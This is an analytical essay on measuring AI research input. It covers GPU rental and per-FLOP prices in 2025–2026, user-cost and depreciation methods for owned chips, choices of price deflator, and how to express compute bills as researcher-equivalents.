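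Over a longer period the two errors can cancel. The March 2026 rate of $2.35 was also the middle of the range in the second quarter of 2024, so for a lab paying these rates, spending and GPU-hours grew by the same factor between those two dates. For most of the time in between, though, spending was a misleading measure of growth in GPU-hours. A study that stops in 2025 has data only on the fall in prices, and extending its deflator into 2026 at the old rate of decline would count higher prices as additional compute.

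Using the wrong index can also misstate the size of a price change, even if it gets the direction right. A lab that spent the same amount in October 2025 as in late 2023 got 1.75 times as many GPU-hours according to the one-year rate, and 2.3 times as many according to the composite.

### Did a FLOP get more expensive?

At constant utilization, a chip does the same number of operations per hour whatever its rent, so its price per FLOP rises by the same percentage as its rent. But labs keep moving to newer chips. A B200 performs 2.27 times as many 8-bit operations per hour as an H100, so it is cheaper per operation as long as its rent is less than 2.27 times the H100's.

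The prices below assume 40% utilization on both chips. The B200 readings for March and April are Ornn's, from Tunguz (2026).

| Date | Price used | Chip | Rent per hour | Price per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | one-year contract | H100 | $1.70 | $0.60 |
| March 2026 | one-year contract | H100 | $2.35 | $0.82 |
| Early March 2026 | Ornn | B200 | $2.31 | $0.36 |
| Late April 2026 | Ornn | B200 | $4.95 | $0.76 |
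| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | H100 | $3.28 | $1.15 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | B200 | $6.75 | $1.04 |
| November 28, 2026 | index reported by EconoTimes | H100 | $2.95 | $1.04 |
| November 28, 2026 | index reported by EconoTimes | B200 | $9.52 | $1.47 |

Price per FLOP rose in 2026 on both chips. The fourfold increase for the B200 surely overstates what labs experienced, because the starting price looks odd. In early March, Ornn's B200 price was slightly lower than that of a one-year H100 rental, while people were bidding $14 for B200s on Amazon. But even from late April to late November, the B200's price per FLOP roughly doubled.

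Whether newer chips made up for this increase depends on the month and on whose prices are used. A lab that rented H100s at Ornn's August price of $2.69 and replaced them with B200s in September paid about 10% more per operation. If it had kept the H100s at the new rate, it would have paid 22% more, so switching offset roughly half of the increase. By the end of November, the B200 cost 3.2 times as much as the H100, and switching would have raised the price per operation by 42%. At Nebius's list prices, a customer who switched from an H100 at the old $3.85 to a B200 at the new $8.50 paid 3% less per operation.

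Renters pay for more than arithmetic. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but in September it rented for 1.39 times as much, close to its 1.43-fold advantage in memory speed. By late November the price ratio was 2.3. A lab that needed the memory may have found the H200 worth the higher price, but a calculation based on price per FLOP would count the entire difference as inflation.

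Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in FLOP per dollar describes chip purchases. FLOP per dollar spent on short-term rentals was falling in 2026, so applying the 49% figure to that spending would wrongly show rapid growth.

### When rent is a poor guide to cost

Investors sometimes pay for their stake in a lab with credits for their own cloud services. The accounts may show the credits as a dollar amount, but how much compute they buy depends on the price at which the lab redeems them. At Nebius's October list price, $1 billion of credits would buy about 222 million H100-hours. At the late-November market rate, the same hours would cost about $656 million. Because the lab can spend credits only on the investor's machines, and not on salaries or a cheaper provider, a dollar of credit may be worth less to it than a dollar of cash.

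Old contracts cause a different problem, because the price a lab pays can differ from the market price. Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs on a long contract at $2 per GPU-hour. The market rent doubles to $4, and the lab rents another 20,000 GPUs at the new price. Its hourly bill rises 40%, from $200,000 to $280,000, while its GPU-hours rise 20%. An analyst who deflates the bill by the market index will conclude that the lab's GPU-hours fell by 30%. The correct deflator for measuring quantity is the average price the lab paid, which rose only 17%.

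The market price still matters to such a lab because it is what one more chip costs and roughly what the lab gives up by keeping a chip it could sublet. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them. But many contracts may forbid subletting, and a lab that can't resell its capacity has less reason to value its old chips at the new price.

Rents also include Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia influences the rental market beyond setting chip prices. It holds a $2 billion stake in CoreWeave and has agreed to pay for up to $6.3 billion of capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to Sacra's *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*. Its commitments across all AI clouds stood at $36 billion in July 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors note that the clouds may stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers more. A cloud company with a guaranteed buyer for idle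 chips has less need to cut rents when demand is weak, so rents could stay above the level that competition alone would produce.

When a lab is deciding between another researcher and more chips, the full rent belongs in the cost share, because the lab pays it no matter who gets the profit. But market power distorts comparisons between labs when compute is measured in dollars. Google avoids Nvidia's margin on its own chips, so it will appear to use less compute than a lab that runs the same experiments on rented Nvidia chips.

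## How is owned hardware counted?

A company that owns its chips pays for them once and uses them for years, so it gets no bill for each experiment's compute hours, as it would if it rented. To compare an experiment's compute cost with the salaries of the people who ran it, an analyst has to estimate what the company should charge itself for using its own chips.

### A stock of chips and a year of computing

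The OECD's 2009 manual *Measuring Capital* distinguishes a machine's role as wealth that its owner could sell from its role as a source of services for production. The chips a lab owns on a given day are a stock, while the computing they do over a year is a flow of services, measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Labor is also a flow, since a lab pays for a year of a researcher's work. Comparing a year of salaries with the full value of a chip fleet would mix a flow with a stock, like comparing a year's rent with the price of a house.

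A year's purchases are a poor measure of both the stock of hardware and the services it provides. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 chips at the start of the first year, none in the second and 5,000 at the start of the third. The lab has 10,000 chips in use in the first two years and 15,000 in the third. Its capacity for experiments is therefore 50% higher in the third year than in the first, even though it bought half as many chips.

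Charging the full purchase price of hardware to one training run can greatly overstate the run's cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. That is about 20 times the $40 million in hardware value and energy that they estimated the run used up, because the chips were still worth a lot when it ended.

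### The user cost formula

Economists price a year of a machine's services with a formula that goes back to Dale Jorgenson's work in the 1960s, and they call the result the user cost. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* (Dunn, Doms and colleagues, 2004) describes it as the equivalent of a wage rate for capital, which is why it can be used alongside a salary.

Imagine that a company buys a chip on January 1 for a price P, uses it for a year and sells it on December 31. If it had lent the money out at interest rate i instead, it would have P(1 + i) at the end of the year. The year's use therefore cost P(1 + i) minus the resale price. The resale price differs from P for two reasons. The chip is a year older, which takes off a fraction δ, and the price of equivalent new hardware has changed by a fraction π, which is negative when prices fall. The resale price is then about P(1 − δ +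 π), and subtracting it gives

user cost = P × (i + δ − π) + power and operations.

The company does not know π in advance, so the formula uses the change it expects. Interest belongs in the formula even if the company paid cash, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. The OECD points out that an owner who charged only enough rent to cover a machine's depreciation would make a permanent loss.

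The sign of π is easy to get wrong. If equivalent new hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, π is −0.30, and subtracting it adds 30% of the purchase price to the cost. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives a formula for AI capital that defines π with the opposite sign, as the rate at which AI capital gets cheaper relative to other goods. The formula still subtracts π, although the paper's own derivation requires adding it.

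Counting obsolescence twice is a more common error. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a personal computer that costs $1,000 new and loses 45% of its value in a year. New models still cost $1,000 but are 25% better, so computing of a fixed quality has become roughly 25% cheaper. That price fall belongs in π, and only the remaining 20% belongs in δ, which covers wear, approaching retirement and the loss of value when a machine can no longer run current software. An analyst who set δ to 45% and also included the 25% fall in prices would count a loss of 70%.

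The split between δ and π depends on the price index. Dunn and colleagues found that PCs lost about half their value each year. With a price index built from their own data, δ averaged about 22% a year over the first five years. With the official US index, which fell more slowly, it was just over 34%. Their data give a much better estimate of the total loss than of either part, so δ and π should come from the same data.

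### The hourly cost of a B200

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) prices a B200 at $40,000. It also estimates that the price of 16-bit computing speed on data-center chips has been falling 30% a year, so π is −0.30. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that one research cluster replaced 0.82% of its H100s a year, so δ is about 1%.

The other figures come from Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center filled with GB200 racks, which costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers by 0.24 to get an annual cost, which matches a five-year life and an interest rate of about 6.4%. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total. The other 40%, or $3.4 million per megawatt, covers networking, power, the building, staff and taxes. At the GB300's 480 chips per megawatt, that is about $0.81 per GPU-hour. GB200 racks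 draw somewhat less power, so the true figure may be lower. By the same numbers, a server costs about $44,000 per chip, so $40,000 is a plausible price for a B200 and its share of the server.

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 6.4% of $40,000 | 0.29 |
| Wear (δ) | 1% of $40,000 | 0.05 |
| Cheaper equivalent hardware (−π) | 30% of $40,000 | 1.37 |
| Power | 2.08 kW × 71% average load × 1.14 for cooling and other overhead × 8.34 cents per kWh | 0.14 |
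| Networking, building, staff and taxes | $0.81 less power | 0.67 |
| Total | | 2.52 |

Many published estimates leave out interest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), for example, spreads the price of a 120,000-yuan chip over three years, adds power and maintenance, and arrives at $0.78 an hour. Interest at 6.4% on the chip's purchase price would add $0.12 an hour.

Over half of the B200's cost comes from the expected fall in the price of new hardware, which nobody can observe. If the owner expected prices to stay flat for a year because of a shortage, the cost would drop to $1.15 an hour. If the owner expected them to fall 60%, it would rise to $3.89. The OECD manual quotes statisticians who are uneasy about including this expected price change, because measured price changes are volatile and a company may have no cheap way to sell its machines and collect a gain. Assuming a long-run trend, such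 as a 30% fall, keeps the estimate stable, but the estimate can be badly wrong in an unusual year.

The formula also assumes that a chip's earnings after running costs shrink by the same percentage every year and never reach zero. Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* found this too simple for business computers. A computer needs technical support, and a firm retires it once its output no longer covers that support, even if it still works. For a B200, the equivalent is the $0.81 an hour for power, space and everything else around the server, which a newer chip could use instead. If rents fall 30% a year and these running costs stay the same, a buyer who paid $40,000 would need an initial rent of about $3.80 an hour to break even, and would switch the chip off after a little over four years.

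Both results are far below the market rent for a B200 in late 2026, which reached $9.52 an hour on November 28. At that rate, a B200 in constant use would earn back its purchase price in about six months, after running costs. They are much closer to the prices in five-year bulk contracts for similar chips, which are roughly $2.30 to $4.40 an hour.

Part of the gap between cost and hourly rent is normal, because a cloud company has to pay its sales staff and cover the hours when nobody rents its chips. If customers use a chip 70% of the time, a cost of $2.52 per hour becomes $3.60 per hour sold. The rest of the gap mostly reflects scarcity. Bontadini and colleagues expect rents to equal user cost in competitive equilibrium, since investors would otherwise keep buying chips and renting them out until the gap closed. In 2026 investors could not buy enough chips to close it. 정 reports that companies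 turned to the four-year-old H100 because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newest chips.

### Three things called depreciation

"Depreciation" can mean physical wear, the loss of market value as better chips appear, or the schedule by which a company spreads the cost of a purchase over time in its accounts. These can proceed at very different rates.

Physical wear seems to be slow. Zeoli notes that Google and Microsoft retired older Nvidia chips from their clouds after seven to nine years, and none because the chips had stopped working. The often-cited failure rate of 9% a year from Meta's training of Llama 3 counts interruptions to the job, most of which a restart fixes. The cluster behind the 0.82% figure for H100s replaced only 0.36% of its A100s a year. These rates are based on six replaced cards in total, and the H100s had been running for only 146 days, so the rates are weak evidence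 about wear in later years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that extreme heat wears chips out faster.

Market value falls much faster. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked used prices and found that an A100 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below its launch price almost six years earlier, an average loss of 27% a year. The V100, an Nvidia chip two years older than the A100, had lost 99.4% of its launch price and sold for $60. A cluster of 128 used V100s could still run a 70-billion-parameter language model.

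Management chooses the accounting schedule, within limits set by accounting rules and auditors. Most large companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year until the book value reaches zero.

The table shows one B200 over four years, assuming that its market value falls 30% a year, the owner depreciates it on a six-year straight-line schedule, and the chip has no physical wear.

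| Age in years | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Market value | Book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,250 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | 2,250 | $28,000 | $33,300 |
| 2 | 2,250 | $19,600 | $26,700 |
| 3 | 2,250 | $13,700 | $20,000 |
| 4 | 2,250 | $9,600 | $13,300 |

At 40% utilization, the chip can perform about 2.8 × 10^22 operations in each of these years. Its market value falls 76% over the same period, so measuring compute by the depreciated dollar value of hardware would wrongly show a 76% drop. The error grows with the size of the fleet. If a lab bought just enough new chips each year to keep the market value of its fleet constant, its computing capacity would grow 43% a year, because each dollar of hardware would represent 43% more computing than the year before.

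Dividing the market value by a price index that also falls 30% a year gives the right answer, since it returns the same quantity at every age. But an analyst who has already converted purchases into FLOP or quality-adjusted dollars should not write off another 30% a year, because the conversion already accounts for the arrival of better machines. Whelan credits the economist Stephen Oliner with showing this for computers. The extra write-off would leave the B200 with 24% of its capacity after four years, although it still has all of it.

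Even with the right adjustment, the value of a stock can understate its output, which is what the research input index needs to measure. Whelan's example is a lightbulb that burns at full power for exactly ten years. It loses value every year because it has less time left, but it gives as much light in the ninth year as in the first.

### The dispute over schedules

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were writing off their AI hardware over five or six years. Critics consider this too slow. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Brightman, an investment analyst quoted by Fortune, puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. He defines that life as ending when a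 chip's revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, operating expenses and cost of capital.

Depreciating a $40,000 chip over six years gives a charge of $0.76 an hour, compared with $1.14 over four years and $1.52 over three. The chip does the same work in each case, so an analyst who uses reported depreciation as the cost of compute will find that compute makes up a smaller share of costs at a company with a longer schedule.

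Defenders of long depreciation schedules got new evidence in 2026, when rents for old chips rose. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) treats these rents as a serious problem for Burry's argument. When the H100's rent jumped 22% in a month, Ornn said that under an ordinary depreciation model the chip's value would have been falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the company's chips durable and productive assets, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

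The rents show that a four-year-old H100 is still useful, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year life. They are weaker evidence about what it will earn in its fifth and sixth years, because a shortage raises the rent of every working chip. Someone looking at the same market in October 2025, after two years of falling rents, could have drawn the opposite conclusion. Rajgopal warns that prices in such a thin market can mislead in either direction, and that the fact that old chips still work does not prove the accounting right.

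The A100 has a longer record. If its used price had fallen by a steady 27% a year, it would have been worth 53% of its launch price after two years, while its book value on a six-year straight-line schedule would have been 67%. After five years, the market value would have been 21% and the book value 17%. This suggests that six years is a reasonable total life, but that the schedule records too much of the depreciation late. *DumpsterCluster* complicates the point about timing a little, since it found that chips lose value slowly at first and faster as they age, which is closer to the straight-line pattern. Zeoli agrees that timing is the main problem, because in his view a chip earns most of its money early and no large cloud company's schedule reflects this.

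Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to six-year straight-line depreciation with no value left at the end. Lenders lose money if they overestimate how long their collateral lasts, so their agreement is some evidence for a six-year life, though they can also rely on CoreWeave's customer contracts.

### Spreading hardware cost over training runs

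Cottier and colleagues needed a cost for individual training runs, many of them on chips that the developer owned. They started with the price of a chip and multiplied it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network between servers. They assumed that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value each year, or about 28%, based on the long-run improvement in chip performance per dollar. A run's share of the cost was then

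hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32,

where 0.32 is the 28% annual loss restated as a continuous rate.

An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Adding its server, using a specific multiplier of 1.66, and its share of the network brought the total to about $30,600. Under the formula, an hour on that chip costs $1.13 when it is new and $0.82 a year later. This 28% drop is close to the 27% of their value that used A100s later lost each year.

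This is the user cost formula without the interest term, plus a separate estimate for energy. Cottier and colleagues did not account for financing; interest at 6.4% would have raised the hardware charge by about a fifth. They also left out the data center building. Their results were not very sensitive to the depreciation rate. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 cut costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Faster depreciation uses up a larger fraction of a chip's value each hour, but it also leaves the chip worth less when the run begins.

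They checked the depreciation method against cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average but a similar growth rate since 2016 (2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold). Published costs for two models gave the depreciation method mixed support. The final training run of BLOOM, a model from an open research project, probably cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the depreciation estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million than to the rental estimate of $2 million. Meta's reported cost for OPT-175B was $1.98 million, which is closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the depreciation estimate of $0.7 million.

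Whitfill and Wu apply rental prices to owned chips. They acknowledge that renting and owning may differ in cost when Nvidia dominates the market, but cite an Epoch AI paper that found the two costs fairly similar. If they mean the work of Cottier and colleagues, the similarity holds for growth rates but not for levels. If rent were always twice the owner's cost, using it would not change an estimate of growth, but it would overstate compute's share of spending.

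To include experiments, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute used in the final training run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. Later evidence makes this range look low for the largest labs. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a factor of about 10, though the factor may have been lower when OpenAI was training GPT-4.

Epoch AI's 2026 data center model does include financing. The 0.24 by which it multiplies the price of servers is a capital recovery factor, the constant yearly payment that returns the purchase price with interest over the life of the equipment:

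capital recovery factor = i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−N)),

where N is the life in years. The assumed life matters a great deal. The one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's main estimate, about $13 billion if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

This method's constant payment prices an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. For a $40,000 B200, the charge is $1.10 an hour throughout its life. The user cost formula, before running costs, gives $1.71 in the first year and about $0.41 in the fifth, as the chip's value falls. A fast-growing lab has mostly young chips, so the constant payment would understate its computing costs.

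## How can compute and labor be made comparable?

Once an hour of compute has a price, from either a rental contract or the user cost formula, an analyst can add a lab's compute bill to its payroll. This dollar total can rise because the lab employs more researchers or uses more compute, or because wages or compute prices have gone up. Only the added researchers and compute count as growth in research input.

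### From spending to quantity

One way to separate the two is to measure the growth of labor and of compute directly and average them, weighting each by its share of spending. The other is to start from total spending and take out the changes in price. Cunningham and colleagues show that these come to the same thing. Spending on researchers and experiments is wL + pE. Payroll grows at the rate g_w + g_L, the compute bill grows at g_p + g_E, and the total grows at the average of these rates, weighted by cost share:

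g_spend = S_L(g_w + g_L) + S_E(g_p + g_E).

Putting the prices together and the quantities together gives

g_spend = (S_L g_w + S_E g_p) + (S_L g_L + S_E g_E).

The first bracket is the inflation rate of the lab's inputs, g_prices. The second is the cost-share formula for g_R. Therefore

g_R = g_spend − g_prices.

The split into two brackets is arithmetic, so it holds for any lab. The assumption that labs minimize costs is needed only to call the second bracket research input.

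Suppose a lab spends 40% of its research budget on researchers and 60% on renting H100s, and doubles both amounts over a year. Pay per researcher rises 10%, and the rent falls from $2.80 to $1.95 an hour, as the one-year contract rate did between early 2024 and early 2025. The lab then has 1.82 times as many researchers and 2.87 times as many GPU-hours. Weighting the logarithms of these ratios by budget share gives 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 1.06 = 0.87, so research input grew 2.39-fold. Subtracting price growth from spending growth gives the same result. Spending grew by 0.69 in logarithms and g_prices is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.36 = −0.18, so research input grew by 0.69 + 0.18 = 0.87.

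The cost shares stay constant in this example because both bills double. When the shares change, statisticians usually average their values at the start and end of the period, and the two methods then give nearly the same result.

Starting from spending is attractive because companies disclose it more readily than the number of chips they use for research. But this approach still requires choosing a unit, because the unit depends on the price used as the deflator. Dividing by a price per GPU-hour gives growth in GPU-hours, while dividing by a price per FLOP gives growth in FLOP.

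It also requires a suitable deflator. Cunningham and colleagues observe that no ready-made one exists for AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not. In the data that Whitfill and Wu used, compute became dramatically cheaper relative to wages. Short-term compute rents have risen since then, so "fall rapidly" is a poor description of 2026, but the difficulty is the same whether compute prices rise or fall. A ready-made index would fit only if compute prices and researcher wages changed at the same rate, or if the index happened to contain both in a lab's own proportions. Cunningham and colleagues would like each lab to construct its own deflator and publish it with its total yearly research spending. A lab could construct one far better than an outsider because it knows what it pays for each contract and each grade of employee.

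### Deflating by inflation or by wages

General inflation is the easiest deflator to find. A consumer price index mostly follows things like rent, food and cars, and says nothing about what a lab pays for either input. If π_c is general inflation, deflating by it gives a growth rate that is wrong by

S_L(g_w − π_c) + S_E(g_p − π_c).

When researchers' pay rises faster than consumer prices and compute gets cheaper, the two terms have opposite signs, so the result can look reasonable by accident.

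Economists who study research usually deflate by wages instead. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided US investment in intellectual property, mostly research and development, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They call the result the effective number of researchers. An OECD explanation describes it as the number of scientists the money would hire if none of it went on equipment or materials. By this measure, US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity is the growth in output that more labor and capital don't explain, divided by research effort. The rise in effort therefore accounts for most of the fall in productivity, and any error in the deflator directly affects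 the size of that estimated fall.

It may seem odd to divide spending on laboratory equipment by a wage. In slides for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen justify it with a model in which research uses up ordinary goods. Let the economy's output be Y = C^θ (BN)^(1−θ), where C is capital, N is the number of workers and B is the level of technology. Research takes a share s of output, and each unit of output spent on research yields α units of new technology. Technology then grows at the rate

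g_B = α (C/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × sN.

The ratio of capital to output is fairly stable over long periods, so growth depends on sN, where s is the share of output spent on research and N is the number of workers. In a competitive economy the wage is (1−θ)Y/N, where Y is output and 1−θ is labor's share of it. Dividing research spending, sY, by this wage gives sN/(1−θ), which is sN times a constant.

So the wage deflator can be correct even when much of the money buys equipment. But in this model the equipment is ordinary output, which gets cheaper relative to wages only as fast as the whole economy becomes more productive, perhaps 1% or 2% a year. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023.

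Applied to a compute bill, the wage deflator gives a growth rate of g_p + g_E − g_w, which differs from the true g_E by the gap between compute inflation and wage inflation. For total spending, the error shrinks in proportion to compute's share:

g_spend − g_w = g_R − S_E(g_w − g_p).

When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the wage deflator understates research input and so overstates the returns to research. When compute prices rise faster than wages, both errors reverse.

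The table continues the example of the lab that doubles its spending, with consumer prices rising 3%. The last column replaces the fall in rent with the 38% rise from October 2025 to March 2026.

| What the analyst divides spending by | Measured growth if rent falls 30% | Measured growth if rent rises 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and rent, weighted by cost share | 2.39-fold | 1.59-fold |
| Pay only | 1.82-fold | 1.82-fold |
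| Consumer prices | 1.94-fold | 1.94-fold |
| Rent only | 2.87-fold | 1.45-fold |

The wage deflator gives the same answer in both columns because it does not account for rent. A study that used it for 2024 to 2026 would first miss much of the growth in research input and then report higher prices as growth.

### Adjusting for better chips

A deflator for compute also has to account for new products. If a lab replaces H100s with B200s, its average price per GPU-hour rises, but the chips are also better.

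The simplest remedy is a matched-model index. A statistician compares each product's price with that of exactly the same product a period earlier, then averages the changes. A new chip enters the index only once it has prices from two periods. An equally weighted matched-model index of the four chips whose prices Nebius raised in October 2026 rose about 19%.

A hedonic index instead estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. For chips, one could fit a regression such as

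ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(arithmetic speed) + b₂ ln(memory size) + b₃ ln(memory speed) + d_t,

using many chips and dates. The term d_t is the price level at date t for a chip of fixed quality, and its changes form the index. Price per FLOP is an extreme case, in which b₁ is 1 and memory is worth nothing.

These methods can give very different results. For example, suppose the Nebius customer who switched from H100s at $3.85 to B200s at $8.50 kept total spending the same.

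| Deflator | Change in price | Implied change in the customer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per GPU-hour | +121% | −55% |
| Matched-model index | +19% | −16% |
| Price per 8-bit operation | −3% | +3% |

The matched-model figure falls in between because the index values the new chip by its price. Before the increase, Nebius charged 1.86 times as much for a B200 as for an H100, so the index in effect counts one B200 as 1.86 H100s. By 8-bit speed, one B200 would count as 2.27 H100s. The price ratio also changes with scarcity, and it was 3.2 at late November's market rates. If the B200 were added to the index at those rates, its measured quality would be much higher than if it were added at Nebius's earlier prices, even though the chip had not changed.

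Bontadini and colleagues argue that hedonic regressions are a poor fit for AI systems, because the method needs a stable list of measurable characteristics and AI systems often improve in jumps. Their argument is about finished models. The method suits chips better, since manufacturers publish the relevant specifications. But only a handful of leading chips are on the rental market at one time, and the newer ones tend to be better in every respect, so it would be hard to separate the value of memory from the value of arithmetic with a regression.

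Official statistics offer little help. Indices for computers and semiconductors track purchase prices for many kinds of equipment, including laptops and phone chips that no lab would use for experiments, and purchase prices can move differently from rents, as they did in 2026. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis also builds a software deflator from input costs and matched models. Bontadini and colleagues consider it serviceable for traditional software, though it understates improvements there too, and conclude that no official deflator captures the falling price of AI capital. International guidance that they cite recommends tracking cloud computing prices by pricing the bill of a representative heavy user. That bill would probably include a lot of storage and ordinary business software, and relatively little time on large GPU clusters.

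Bontadini and colleagues built their own index from the prices that AI companies charge for using their models. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the price of a token from a frontier model fell 24.5% a year. Adjusted for model capability, it fell 38.5% a year. These trends are based on only 19 model releases and are imprecise (the 95% range for the adjusted index runs from 14% to 56%).

This index might suit the inference that labs buy for AI research agents, but it is the wrong deflator for experiment compute. Part of the 38.5% comes from software progress (better model designs and training methods). Deflating a compute bill with this index would count that progress as additional research input, making the estimated returns to research too low.

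### How many chips cost as much as a researcher?

Prices also allow direct conversion between compute and labor. Renting an H100 for all 8,760 hours of a year costs $20,586 at the March 2026 contract rate of $2.35 an hour. A researcher who costs $1 million a year therefore costs the same as about 49 H100s, or about 35 at Ornn's September rate of $3.28.

A million dollars a year is less than the average compensation at one leading lab. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the company's updated prospectus that compensation averaged $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. Dividing the quarterly bill by this average gives about 5,300 employees. They include people in sales, legal and administration, who probably earn less than the researchers. If half the staff did research and earned twice as much as the rest, a researcher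 would cost $1.71 million a year.

| Yearly cost per person | H100s at $2.35 an hour | H100s at $3.28 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 49 | 35 |
| $1.28 million, Anthropic's average | 62 | 45 |
| $1.71 million, if researchers earn twice as much as other staff | 83 | 60 |

Anthropic's pay figure is for the third quarter of 2026, so the September rent is the better match, and 45 is a more sensible estimate than 62. Anthropic may pay a different rate, though. At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Cape Fear Advisors calculated for Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, an average employee costs as much as 28 chips, some of them newer than the H100.

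The conversion can also restate a compute bill as people, which is what the wage deflator does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to You. At the average pay, that would employ about 31,000 people for the quarter, almost six times the actual staff. (A lot of this compute serves customers, so the figure says little about research.)

Researcher-years are an unreliable unit for comparing compute across dates because prices change. A lab with 49,000 H100s and researchers who each cost $1 million a year has compute worth about 1,000 researcher-years at the March rent and 1,400 at the September rent, even though it could run no more experiments in September than in March. An analyst who wants to express compute in researcher-years over time should use the prices from a single date throughout.

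### Does equal cost mean equal value?

The conversion shows what the lab could buy for the same money. The lab must be at its cost minimum for the conversion to also imply that 45 H100s contribute as much to research as one more person. At that minimum, the ratio of the two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each input adds to research.

Even then, the equality holds only for small changes. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 49,000 H100s at the March prices, and its research input is measured by a Cobb-Douglas index with equal weights. Trading one researcher for 49 more chips hardly changes research input. Trading 500 researchers for 24,500 chips also keeps spending the same, but research input falls 13%, because each remaining researcher adds more than before and each additional chip adds less.

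A lab can be away from its cost minimum for ordinary reasons. It may be short of chips, unable to find anyone good enough for an open position, or bound by a four-year contract for chips it ordered when its plans were different.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would provide a check on the market exchange rate. If managers thought doubling compute would help much more than doubling staff, while the lab spent about the same on each, the market rate would be a bad guide to research value. Managers may misjudge this, so Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labor and compute, but they concede it would be expensive.

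### Heads, payroll and talent

Labor has the same measurement problems as compute, though studies of AI research discuss them less. Headcount, like GPU-hours, ignores differences in quality, so a new graduate and a famous scientist count as one each. Payroll, like a compute bill, combines quantity, quality and price, so it can grow because the lab employs more people, employs better people or pays more for the same people.

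Even the headcount is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but warn that the number of researchers may not have grown at the same rate. If a lab goes from 1,000 employees to 2,500 while its research staff goes from 500 to 1,000, total headcount overstates the growth of research labor. Total staff is likely to grow faster than research staff at a company that is starting to sell its products. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers, so that each group could enter the index as its own input.

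Dividing payroll by a wage may account for differences in researchers' ability, but the result depends on which wage is used. Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen note that deflating research spending by the wage weights researchers by their pay, so someone who earns three times the standard wage counts as three standard researchers. Dividing a lab's payroll by its own average pay gives its headcount. Dividing it by an outside wage, such as the average earnings of college graduates, counts raises that outpace the national trend as additional labor. If a bidding war doubles the pay of 1,000 researchers in a year when graduate earnings rise 3%, measured research labor rises 94%, even though the same people are doing the work.

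Bontadini and colleagues take a middle approach in their industry-level data. They take the growth in compensation per hour and subtract an index of changes in the makeup of the workforce. If average pay rises 20% and a shift toward more skilled workers accounts for 8 percentage points of that, the remaining 12 count as wage inflation. A lab could do the same with its own job grades. But grades and degrees are a weak guide to researchers' ability, since two people with the same doctorate and experience can differ enormously in how good their ideas are.

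It is hard to tell from pay alone whether a highly paid researcher is also highly able. A lab that offers several times the usual salary presumably believes the researcher is unusual. But the offer also depends on how many rivals want the same person, and a lab may pay to keep someone away from a competitor. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after one year. Even if the package covered only one year, nobody would count that person as about 800 average Anthropic employees. When pay across the field rises within a year or two, it seems safer to treat most of the rise as a price change, because the supply of experienced people can't improve that fast. Over a decade, better training and selection could account for more of the rise.

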